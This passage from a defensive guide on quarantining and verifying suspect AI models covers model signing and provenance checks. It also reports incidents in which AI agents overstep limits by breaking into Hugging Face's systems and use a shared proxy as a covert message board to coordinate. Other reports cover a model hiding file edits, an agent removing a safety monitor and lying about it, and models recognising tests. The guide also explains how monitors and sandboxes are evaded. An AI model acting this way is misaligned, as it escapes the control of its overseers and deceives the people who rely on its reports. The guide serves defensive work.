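The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the guidance on AI supply chains mentioned earlier, with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance treats data and models differently.

The agencies explicitly ask organisations to quarantine external data on the isolated systems described earlier. They say organisations should run automated tests for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move the data to internal systems only after verifying a base level of security.

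In the section on models, the agencies make no such request for isolated storage. They ask organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it and to monitor its performance continuously. Organisations should prefer file formats that cannot run code, choose reputable suppliers, and treat everything from the web as untrusted. They should also verify hashes and signatures, and test the model's behaviour at the start and periodically afterwards. The agencies also ask for a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, with each new version going through the same process. This amounts to pinning, although the agencies don't use the word. They recommend further measures, including scanning tools, but warn that it can be hard to verify how well such tools work.

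An operator could follow the guidance's section on models and still validate them on a machine with production access. Treating models less strictly than data is hard to justify, because the agencies warn that a model file can run malicious code when someone loads it, and that such files get past the checks on sharing platforms. The guidance is advisory and lets organisations set their own priorities, so operators can apply the stricter rule for data to models as well.

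### When the examining system is the target

A system that opens files from strangers will eventually open one made to attack it. Hugging Face, for example, automatically processes datasets that its users upload, and a malicious dataset let the OpenAI agent in.

The agent used two weaknesses, both of which Hugging Face at first described as ways to run code. The company's later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), distinguishes them, as does its summary in Schneier on Security. One weakness let a dataset make the processing machine return the contents of its local files, including passwords and access tokens. The other let text in a dataset's settings run as a program.

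From there the agent collected more credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* highlights one shared credential, which a configuration error had given full administrator rights over several groups of machines. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that some of the company's barriers refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agent still opened one secret record containing 136 keys. Security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The agent was active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

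Afterwards the company fixed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also blocked its processing jobs from reaching the cloud service that issues machine credentials.

The agent had obtained permission to write to some of the company's source code, so the company then had to find out whether the agent had changed anything that customers use. Reviewers found no unauthorised changes to the code or to the automated steps that build software from it. Published container images and packages all matched their expected hashes. The agent had read an internal database, but the reviewers found no sign that it had written to the database. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to its test. The later report confirmed that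 customer-facing models were unaffected.

Dubach cautions that these findings cover only what the company examined. The database finding, for instance, applies only to the machines whose records the company reviewed. The hash comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a complete record of what the intruder did. But it does require a list of expected hashes that the intruder couldn't edit, which is a good reason to keep that list in a separate account.

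The intrusion supports the rule that any holding area should parse files without executing them and should isolate the parser. A parser is the part of a program that works out a file's structure. It can read a chat template as text without running it and list the instructions in a pickle file without carrying them out. Following this rule would have blocked the weakness that let a dataset's settings run as a program.

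It would not have blocked the other one, since the machine exposed its credentials without running any of the intruder's code. According to noze, the service checked which web addresses a dataset could point to but didn't check for paths to local files. Sergey Bratus, in guidance on data intake for the US defence research agency DARPA, warns that if a program relies on a relationship in the data without checking it, later code will act on it. Parsers also have ordinary bugs. MITRE's *Formally Verified Parsers* lists memory errors that a crafted file can exploit, and cases where two parsers read the same file differently, so a scanner could approve a file that the loader interprets differently.

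Operators can't count on finding every such flaw in advance, so they should run the parser where an attacker would gain very little by exploiting one. The operator gives it one file at a time, on a machine with no credentials, no network access and no other files worth reading, and stops it if it takes too long or uses too much memory. The agent retrieved the output of its commands partly through Hugging Face's own programming interface and partly through datasets on the platform, so blocking internet access alone may not stop a leak. The parser should also be able to return only a short report in a fixed format, to a program that treats the report as untrusted, which leaves an intruder much less room to send data out.

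## Isolating a model that can act on its surroundings

Weights in storage do nothing, so a holding area can keep a suspect model as safely as any other file. But an examiner has to run the model to see how it behaves. A capable model with tools can then send requests over a network, use passwords it finds and save files that a later run will read. It can also look for gaps in its containment and try far more of them in an hour than a person could.

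Much of the public evidence on isolating such models comes from OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the break-in that a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, is not enough by itself to contain a highly capable model. This could soon matter to more than the few organisations that examine models as capable as OpenAI's newest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models, which anyone can download, will soon reach comparable capabilities.

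An examiner can often begin by giving the model no tools and writing its output to a file. The model can then affect only the people and programs that read the file. This setup is enough to test how the model answers questions, but not how it uses tools.

### What to cut off or replace

Isolating a model starts with its network connections, including those it has no reason to use. After July, OpenAI removed many of the links between its research machines and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its own agents attack the system. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services, and each weakness gave limited internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a sensible standard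 for such links: taking over one workload or supporting service should not be enough for an intruder to reach the internet or another internal network.

Physically separating the machines from the internet would be stricter. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said this would require research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the benefit would justify the cost. The objection is much weaker for an organisation that wants to examine one downloaded model, because it can use a few computers with no network connection and have someone carry the results out.

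To give models something to browse while isolated, OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but none of these connects to the live internet. An examiner could similarly give a suspect model an imitation mail server or payment system.

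Someone should test the isolation before each run instead of trusting its description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

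The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

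No credential on the examining machine should work anywhere else. If a test requires a login, the examiner can create an account that exists only inside the test. Any attempt to use it elsewhere will fail and be easy to recognise in the logs.

Shared storage is an easily overlooked way for agents in separate runs to communicate. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 an agent in a training run left a note in the company's package proxy, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents in other runs found such notes and replied, using the proxy as a message board. Each run therefore needs its own storage, which the examiner copies when the run ends and never attaches to another run.

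Messages between agents are a problem for security and for the reliability of test results. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had identified this as unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. If an examiner runs a model a hundred times and the runs can read each other's notes, the results are not a hundred independent observations, because an idea from one run may explain all of them. OpenAI now lets its agents communicate only with agents it has authorised.

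The model also shouldn't be able to read or change the settings of its own evaluation. Some of OpenAI's agents found the published paper and code for the test they were taking, and concluded that the correct answer would not be enough to pass. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader worked differently from the published code. The grader, the answers and the monitor's settings belong on a separate machine that receives the model's output and sends nothing back.

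OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. An examiner can reduce the pressure by leaving out tasks with no known solution or accepting "no solution found" as an answer.

### What to keep

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion. The company had been less careful with other evidence two weeks earlier. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity brought down the package proxy, its security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the proxy. This also erased the agents' message board. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people leading the response didn't understand their significance. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Shared storage, like an agent's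 memory, needs to be copied before anyone clears it, even when the problem looks like an ordinary outage.

The most useful records are transcripts, which contain everything a model wrote and did during a run. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 of them for unauthorised access and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August 2026 that set turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar severity. These searches were possible only because the company had also kept the records of runs that did not look suspicious at the time.

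The model must not be able to edit these records. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend write-once storage, which a holding area also uses for files.

An organisation that trained the suspect model should also keep its checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. In one training run that contributed to OpenAI's research model, unauthorised messages between agents became more common as training went on. If the suspect model similarly developed unwanted behaviour during training, an earlier checkpoint may show less of it, and comparing checkpoints can reveal roughly when it began.

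The search has to cover the model's output as well as its copies, because a hash search can't find where that output was used. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the same guidelines, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

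During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents search its research environments for weaknesses. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. That is a narrower claim than finding no route at all. The agents did find previously unknown flaws, including some in the virtual machines. OpenAI now runs such tests continually and uses them as part of the safety case, a written argument with evidence that a training run is safe enough to proceed.

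Training now takes place behind three barriers. Sandboxes limit the model's permissions, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

OpenAI also built a central stop mechanism called Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job has an identifier, and that the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before returning any output. If someone has halted the job, Control Room denies the request. The delay arises because the software reuses each permission for a short time. If Control Room itself fails, frontier models produce no output until it is working again.

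The 35 seconds cover only the last step. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. A model can do a great deal in that time, and halting it doesn't recall messages it has already sent, so the network barriers have to contain it until someone gives the order to pause. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

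OpenAI requires a safety review before its own staff can use a research model, and another before publication. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can let a model reach more of the internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure. An operator who lets colleagues try out a quarantined model has therefore in effect released it, and should require the same approval as for any other release.

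This account of the measures comes largely from OpenAI. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November the company agreed to give four outside evaluators access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

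Anthropic has taken some similar steps. It began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay had nothing to do with security incidents. In August, the group Guidelight AI Standards looked for public plans to contain a model that escapes control. It found parts of one from OpenAI and none from Anthropic or Meta, according to Blasting News' *Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and Meta may have unpublished plans.

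### Why a model's own account is not verification

When an examiner asks a suspect model what it did and why, the answer comes from the weights under suspicion. Anyone who tampered with those weights may have changed the answers too. Even without tampering, the model may give a false account.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that edited a file without permission, removed the traces and called this tidying up. Researchers who measured the model's internal activity found patterns they associate with concealment. Anthropic says such cover-ups were extremely rare, and the final version seems to behave better. Separately, during coding work at OpenAI, an agent removed a safety monitor and then lied about it.

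An examiner can still use a model's statements to decide where to look. OpenAI's investigators learned a good deal from the reasoning agents wrote down as they worked, including the agents' doubts about whether the attack was allowed. The examiner has to confirm each point from logs that the model could not edit.

Written reasoning may also leave out more than it used to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier could only solve those that would take about six. An examiner therefore can't assume that harmless-looking reasoning contains everything that led to an action.

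### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model acts the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which has become hard to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure than whether the model considered that it might be in a test. It counted only the transcripts in which internal readings link awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour,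 or in which direction.

If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, an examiner can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is below about 0.3%. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96% of the time, only 40 of the tests show how it behaves when it doesn't. The examiner can then be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is below about 7%. This is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test may well behave as it always does, but the examiner usually can't tell whether it does.

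Experiments suggest that models often behave better when they believe they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding such awareness reduced it. Believing it is in a test could also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the task was to attack, and a model that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, despite having access to the same models, disagree on whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

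Isolation probably makes this worse. A machine with saved web pages, invented accounts and no real users gives a model many reasons to suspect a test. But connecting the machine to the real internet to make the test more convincing would not be worth the risk, as AISI's nine runs showed.

More realistic test inputs are a safer remedy. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how the new model would respond once deployed. An operator could do the same with its own logs, after removing any passwords. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a poor remedy because, as Hobbhahn warns, it may make its awareness of being tested less visible without making it less common.

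OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often a model recognises a test and setting a level above which work may not proceed. An examiner can apply the same rule to a quarantined model by treating a clean result as inconclusive if the model recognises tests more often than that level allows. Transcripts from before the quarantine may then be the best behavioural evidence available, since the model was doing real work and had less reason to suspect a test. They can't rule out a planted backdoor, though.

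## Checking the bytes, the signer and how the model was made

An examiner can check a suspect model's files without running it, so it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test. The examiner can compare the hashes of the finished files with a signed list from the publisher. Checking how the publisher made the files is harder, because only some of the steps give the same result when repeated.

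### Verifying a signed model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, which an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), formalised in June 2025. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged. This file contains the manifest and, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, a single signature over the whole manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, someone could combine validly signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old tokenizer.

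A publisher signs a model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Some publishers use the same key for a long time, while others use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The signer logs in to Sigstore through a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records every signature in a public transparency log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

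To verify a signed model, an examiner does the following:

1. Decide in advance which signers to accept for this model.
2. Check the signature over the manifest with the signer's public key.
3. Compare the signer's identity with the accepted list.
4. If the signer used Sigstore, check that the log contains the signature.
5. Compute the hash of every file and compare it with the manifest.

The standard tool checks the signature before the hashes, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes. Hashing a large model takes time, which would be wasted if the manifest were forged. Checking the hashes first would lead to the same verdict.

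The list of accepted signers is essential because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature in their own name. The tool has no default list, so the examiner has to enter both the expected identity and the login provider. For Granite models, IBM's *signature verification* gives the identity as Granite.Preview@ibm.com. If an attacker replaced the model and signed it from another address, the signature would be valid but the identity wouldn't match the expected one. The examiner should confirm the address somewhere other than the page that supplies the model, since an attacker who controls that page could change both.

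The log lets the real owner of an identity discover signatures they didn't make, but only if they check it, so Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A log entry doesn't show that a signature is legitimate, since a signature made with a stolen identity would appear there too.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its signing procedure uses the company's own certificate and does not include recording the signature in a log. Customers download the certificate from the same service as the models, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Customers can guard against this by keeping a copy of the certificate and asking NVIDIA about any change to it.

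NVIDIA also sells models packaged as ready-to-run services. Its *Model Signature Verification* tells customers of these services to find out which model version the package uses, download that version again, and verify the new download. This verifies the catalogue's copy but not the one already on the machine, so an examiner should run the tool on the quarantined files themselves.

### One file altered, one missing and one extra

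Suppose a signed manifest lists three files: the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. The quarantined folder also has three files, so simply counting them would reveal nothing. The verifier compares them one by one (hashes shortened here):

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file in the folder | What the verifier should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 9f2c… | 9f2c… | Matches |
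| `tokenizer.json` | 41ab… | d07e… | Altered, with both hashes |
| `config.json` | 6b13… | No such file | Missing |
| `loader.py` | Not listed | c85f… | Extra, not covered by the signature |

The model as a whole fails, even though the signature is valid and the weights are intact. The verifier should report the signature's result separately, because a valid signature from an accepted signer means the examiner can trust the manifest and look for the problem in the files. If the signature were invalid, the manifest might be forged, and matching hashes would prove nothing.

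The examiner compares the tokenizer with a fresh copy to find out what changed. The configuration may be missing only because the download was interrupted. The extra script is the most worrying finding, because the publisher didn't approve it and a program that loads the model might run it. If the weights had not matched, the examiner should first have checked that the download was complete. Git, which many people use to download models, can leave small placeholders instead of the large files, so IBM tells users to fetch those files explicitly.

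When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed Granite model, an early version of the signing tool reported only a "Signature mismatch", although the signature itself was fine. Sigstore's *Releases* lists more detailed messages in a later version, along with a fix for a much more serious bug. When verification failed, the command-line tool could still report that it had passed and return a success code. Anyone who automates verification should occasionally check that the tool rejects a deliberately altered model.

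Some settings can hide an extra file. One makes the tool ignore any file that the manifest doesn't list, and an examiner should leave it off. A publisher can also exclude files when signing, and the tool can then skip the same files during verification. One Sigstore example excludes the README file. This is usually harmless, but the fake Privacy Filter's description contained the instructions to run the malware. A publisher could also exclude a chat template, so the examiner should read the list of exclusions and treat every file on it as unsigned.

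### Failures that a valid signature does not prevent

An attacker who takes over a publisher's signing identity can sign a malicious model that passes every step. An attacker can do the same by changing a model inside the publisher's build system, which then signs it as usual. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the LiteLLM compromise as an example.

Signing by a model hub has a similar weakness. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google built with Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. The site automatically signs each model on upload with the identity of the uploader's account and labels it as signed. A model that an attacker uploaded from a stolen account would get the same label.

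After such a theft, customers need to know which signatures predate it. Sigstore's log entries include a timestamp, so an examiner can still accept signatures from before the theft and reject later ones. An ordinary key provides no independent date, so once someone steals it, every signature from that key is in doubt except those the examiner verified and recorded before the theft.

An attacker can also pass off an old version with a known vulnerability as the current one. Its signature is still valid because the publisher did sign it. When OpenSSF announced its format, signatures did not yet include the model's version, though OpenSSF planned to add it. Operators therefore need their own list of withdrawn versions, identified by the hash of each manifest. Pinning, described earlier, also prevents this replay attack, as long as someone removes the pin when the publisher withdraws the version.

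And as the earlier example of poisoned training data showed, a publisher can sign a bad model in good faith.

### How many models are signed

Many models have no signature to verify. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on public hubs. NVIDIA signs its own catalogue and IBM signs Granite models, but these are a tiny fraction of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face.

Ordinary software offers a rough comparison. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 changes to well-known projects. Of the 399,520 changes that people pushed themselves, 9.65% had a correct signature, compared with about 53% of the rest, which came from bots or GitHub's web pages. Signatures seem to be much more common where software adds them automatically, which is a good argument for Kaggle's approach, despite the risk from stolen accounts.

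A missing signature is therefore weak evidence against most models. It is much stronger evidence against a recent model that supposedly comes from NVIDIA's catalogue, because an attacker who can't forge a signature may leave it out. The list of accepted signers should record which publishers always sign, so that the examiner knows when a missing signature is a warning.

If there is no signature or published hash, the examiner can ask the publisher for one through a separate channel, or compare the files with a copy that someone else downloaded earlier. If the copies match, the files haven't changed since that download, though they could have been tampered with before it. If neither is possible, the examiner can only record the hashes on arrival, which will reveal later changes but not earlier ones.

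### If the signature algorithm becomes unsafe

Signatures depend on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve today but may not remain so. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Their statement did not name the affected algorithms.

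Customers therefore can't tell whether model signatures are affected, but they have reason to prepare. The post-quantum standards are meant to replace older methods, including elliptic-curve signatures. The model-signing tool's documentation lists only elliptic-curve keys for signing with a plain key or a hardware device. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that worked on Sigstore, reports that most of the service relies on a single elliptic-curve algorithm.

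Anyone who broke the algorithm could work out a publisher's private key from its public key and sign anything in the publisher's name. They could also backdate the signature, unless it needed an entry in a trustworthy log. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the same danger for digital passports and driving licences. Trail of Bits gives the example of software that stays in use for 20 years but whose signature may become untrustworthy within 10. Models may not stay in use that long, but other models derived from them might.

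The examiner should verify the signature while its algorithm is still secure, then save the manifest's hash, the result and the date in write-once storage. This record will remain useful even if the signature can no longer be trusted, because checking the files later requires only their hashes. The announced weaknesses probably don't affect hashing, since one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is based on hash functions. The examiner can also use separate software to sign the manifest again with a post-quantum algorithm. The new signature adds only a few kilobytes.

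The model-signing tools don't appear to offer post-quantum signatures themselves yet. The documentation of version 1.1.1, from October 2025, has no option for them. Sigstore (2025) planned to let users experiment with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, but not to add it to its public service until there was a well-tested version in Go, the language it uses. Since then, Trail of Bits has helped make the choice of algorithm configurable in several parts of Sigstore and has written its own Go version of ML-DSA.

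*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three prototypes. One adds post-quantum signatures to the log, and the other two protect the certificates. Depending on the prototype, the signature file grows from about 6.5 kilobytes to between 15 and 44 kilobytes. This increase is a burden for a busy log but trivial next to a model of many gigabytes. All three prototypes still use an older algorithm to sign the artifact itself, and the project had not yet chosen between them.

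Protecting only the log still has some value. Hayden-IO, a Sigstore developer, points out that an attacker who recovered a signing key would have to record any new signature in the log, where the key's owner could find it. Customers would benefit only if they required a log entry and someone was monitoring the log.

MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list everything that depends on digital signatures and make sure they can replace the algorithms. NIST plans to retire the older algorithms sooner but has not given new dates. An operator who stores signed models can make a similar list by recording the algorithm used for each signature.

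### Records of how a model was made

A model's signature identifies who approved the files, but not how they made them. That requires provenance records. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, review several formats, whose contents differ considerably:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signature | The path and hash of every file, and who signed them | How the publisher made the files |
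| Build attestation, in the in-toto or SLSA format | The process that produced a file, its inputs and settings, and the file's hash | Whether someone had tampered with the build system |
| AI bill of materials, such as CycloneDX ML-BOM | A list of the model's components | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Draft lifecycle attestation, submitted to the internet standards body IETF | Hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool, and the error allowed in each layer | How to rebuild the tool on another machine |

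When a component comes under suspicion, an operator can use a bill of materials to look up which models contain it. But producers of public models rarely disclose enough to compile one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Producers named a base model for only 29.6% of them and a training dataset for only 7.1%. Some of the models without a named base model may not have had one, but every model had training data.

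*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes requiring better records before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys anything with an outside artifact. A gate would check two sets of claims from the artifact's producer. Training claims cover the datasets, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs. Release claims cover the artifact's identity, file format, embedded code, scan results, tests and the permissions it needs. The producer ties the claims to the artifact's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file.

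The gate checks the signatures, refuses file formats that can run code on loading, and scans the files. It can also use sandbox observations if the organisation has a sandbox. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons. It quarantines any artifact that lacks enough evidence. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model with no signer's identity, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and returns an instruction to convert it to a safe format or obtain a signature or provenance record. If a sandbox run then showed the model contacting outside addresses, the gate would block it.

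Tan and colleagues have not reported any tests of the gate. Their four-page position paper has this one example and a plan for experiments with a compromised software package, a collection of malicious Hugging Face models, and models with planted backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires, so a gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score. They also plan to measure how often the gate stops clean artifacts, which will be more useful. Few public models come with the records the gate requires, so it could quarantine most of them.

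### Why repeating the training proves little

Provenance records are only as reliable as whoever signs them. The obvious way to check them is to repeat the work they describe and compare the results. Software projects already do this. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in the Debian operating system are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt. If a package doesn't match, someone may have tampered with the original build.

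Repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same model, partly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor does many additions at once, and their order can vary from run to run. The software may also choose different routines for the same calculation. These differences are tiny at first but grow over millions of training steps.

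Suppose an attacker breaks into a laboratory's training cluster and plants a backdoor. The cluster signs a valid attestation, as usual. An investigator who repeats the training on clean machines gets different weights, but that would happen without an attack too, so the mismatch doesn't show that there was one. As Cesarano and Monperrus put it, attestations only move the point of trust from the artifact to whoever attests it.

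They propose dividing the work into steps. Preparing the data, converting the file format, quantizing the weights and other steps that always give the same output can be checked by anyone who repeats them and compares hashes. Only the training run then needs an attestation. This would expose tampering in the repeatable steps and let investigators concentrate on the training run, but it can't reveal a backdoor planted during training.

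Cesarano and Monperrus also mention checking whether a repeated run is statistically similar to the original, and using special hardware that signs a statement of what it ran. Neither method exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

### Rebuilding a quantized model

Liu and Tsai tried the rebuilding approach on files in GGUF, a popular format for running compact models on ordinary computers. The person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer, so a signature on the quantized file doesn't show that the file is faithful to the original, but rebuilding the file from the original can show this.

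The usual program, llama.cpp, divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight, often four bits. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. The program searches for the scale that causes the least error, often using an "importance matrix", a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most. Someone makes this file by running the model on sample text.

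Suppose an examiner has a quantized copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and has already verified the full-precision file that the publisher made it from. The publisher's page names the llama.cpp release and provides the importance matrix. On an ordinary Intel-type computer, the examiner runs that release on the verified file with the standard 4-bit setting, then compares the hash of each tensor (an array of numbers in the model) with that of the same tensor in the publisher's copy. Only 260 of the 335 tensors match.

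The other 75 don't match at first because the publisher stored them more precisely than the standard setting does, which the page doesn't mention. This could be mistaken for tampering. The quantized file's header lists each tensor's precision, and when the examiner uses that list, all 335 match. The quantized weights are therefore exactly what this original should produce.

On an Apple computer with default settings, only 193 of the tensors match, even with the right precision list. The program combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice, and the tiny difference sometimes changes the scale. Compiling the program without that feature gives the full 335 matches there too.

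The examiner also needs the publisher's exact importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same sample text, the values typically differed by about 0.005%, which changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A rebuild can't show whether the matrix is benign, because a publisher could have chosen it to produce a harmful result.

Comparing tensors also doesn't check the tokenizer and chat template, which are in the GGUF file's header. Liu and Tsai left the header out of their comparison because llama.cpp can write a local file path into it, which would make a comparison of whole files fail. The examiner has to separately compare the rest of the header with the original, or a template backdoor like the one Fogel and colleagues built would go undetected.

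Liu and Tsai tested eight files from four repositories by one publisher. With the right settings, they rebuilt seven exactly on the Intel-type computer and five on the Apple one. They couldn't reproduce the eighth file on either computer because it was made with an older llama.cpp release, whose output also depends on the publisher's processor. For a separate model, they converted the developer's own files to full-precision GGUF and got exactly the published version. An examiner can therefore sometimes trace a model back to the files its developer released.

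Publishers rarely provide everything an examiner needs for this. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none fully recorded how the publisher had compiled the program. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for 56% to 75% of them, depending on how strictly one counts. An examiner can still guess likely settings. An exact match is conclusive even then, but a mismatch may only mean that the guess was wrong.

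The error allowances in the IETF draft are a poor substitute for an exact match, because small, targeted edits can go undetected. Honest rebuilds of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different machines changed about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Changing a stored code by one step typically moves a weight about twenty times as far, so crude tampering is easy to detect. But Liu and Tsai also made small edits to the weights for a single token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed the change.

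Rebuilding only a random sample of the file has a similar problem. If an attacker alters 10 out of 10,000 blocks, an examiner who checks 100 blocks has about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, the examiner would have to check about 2,600.

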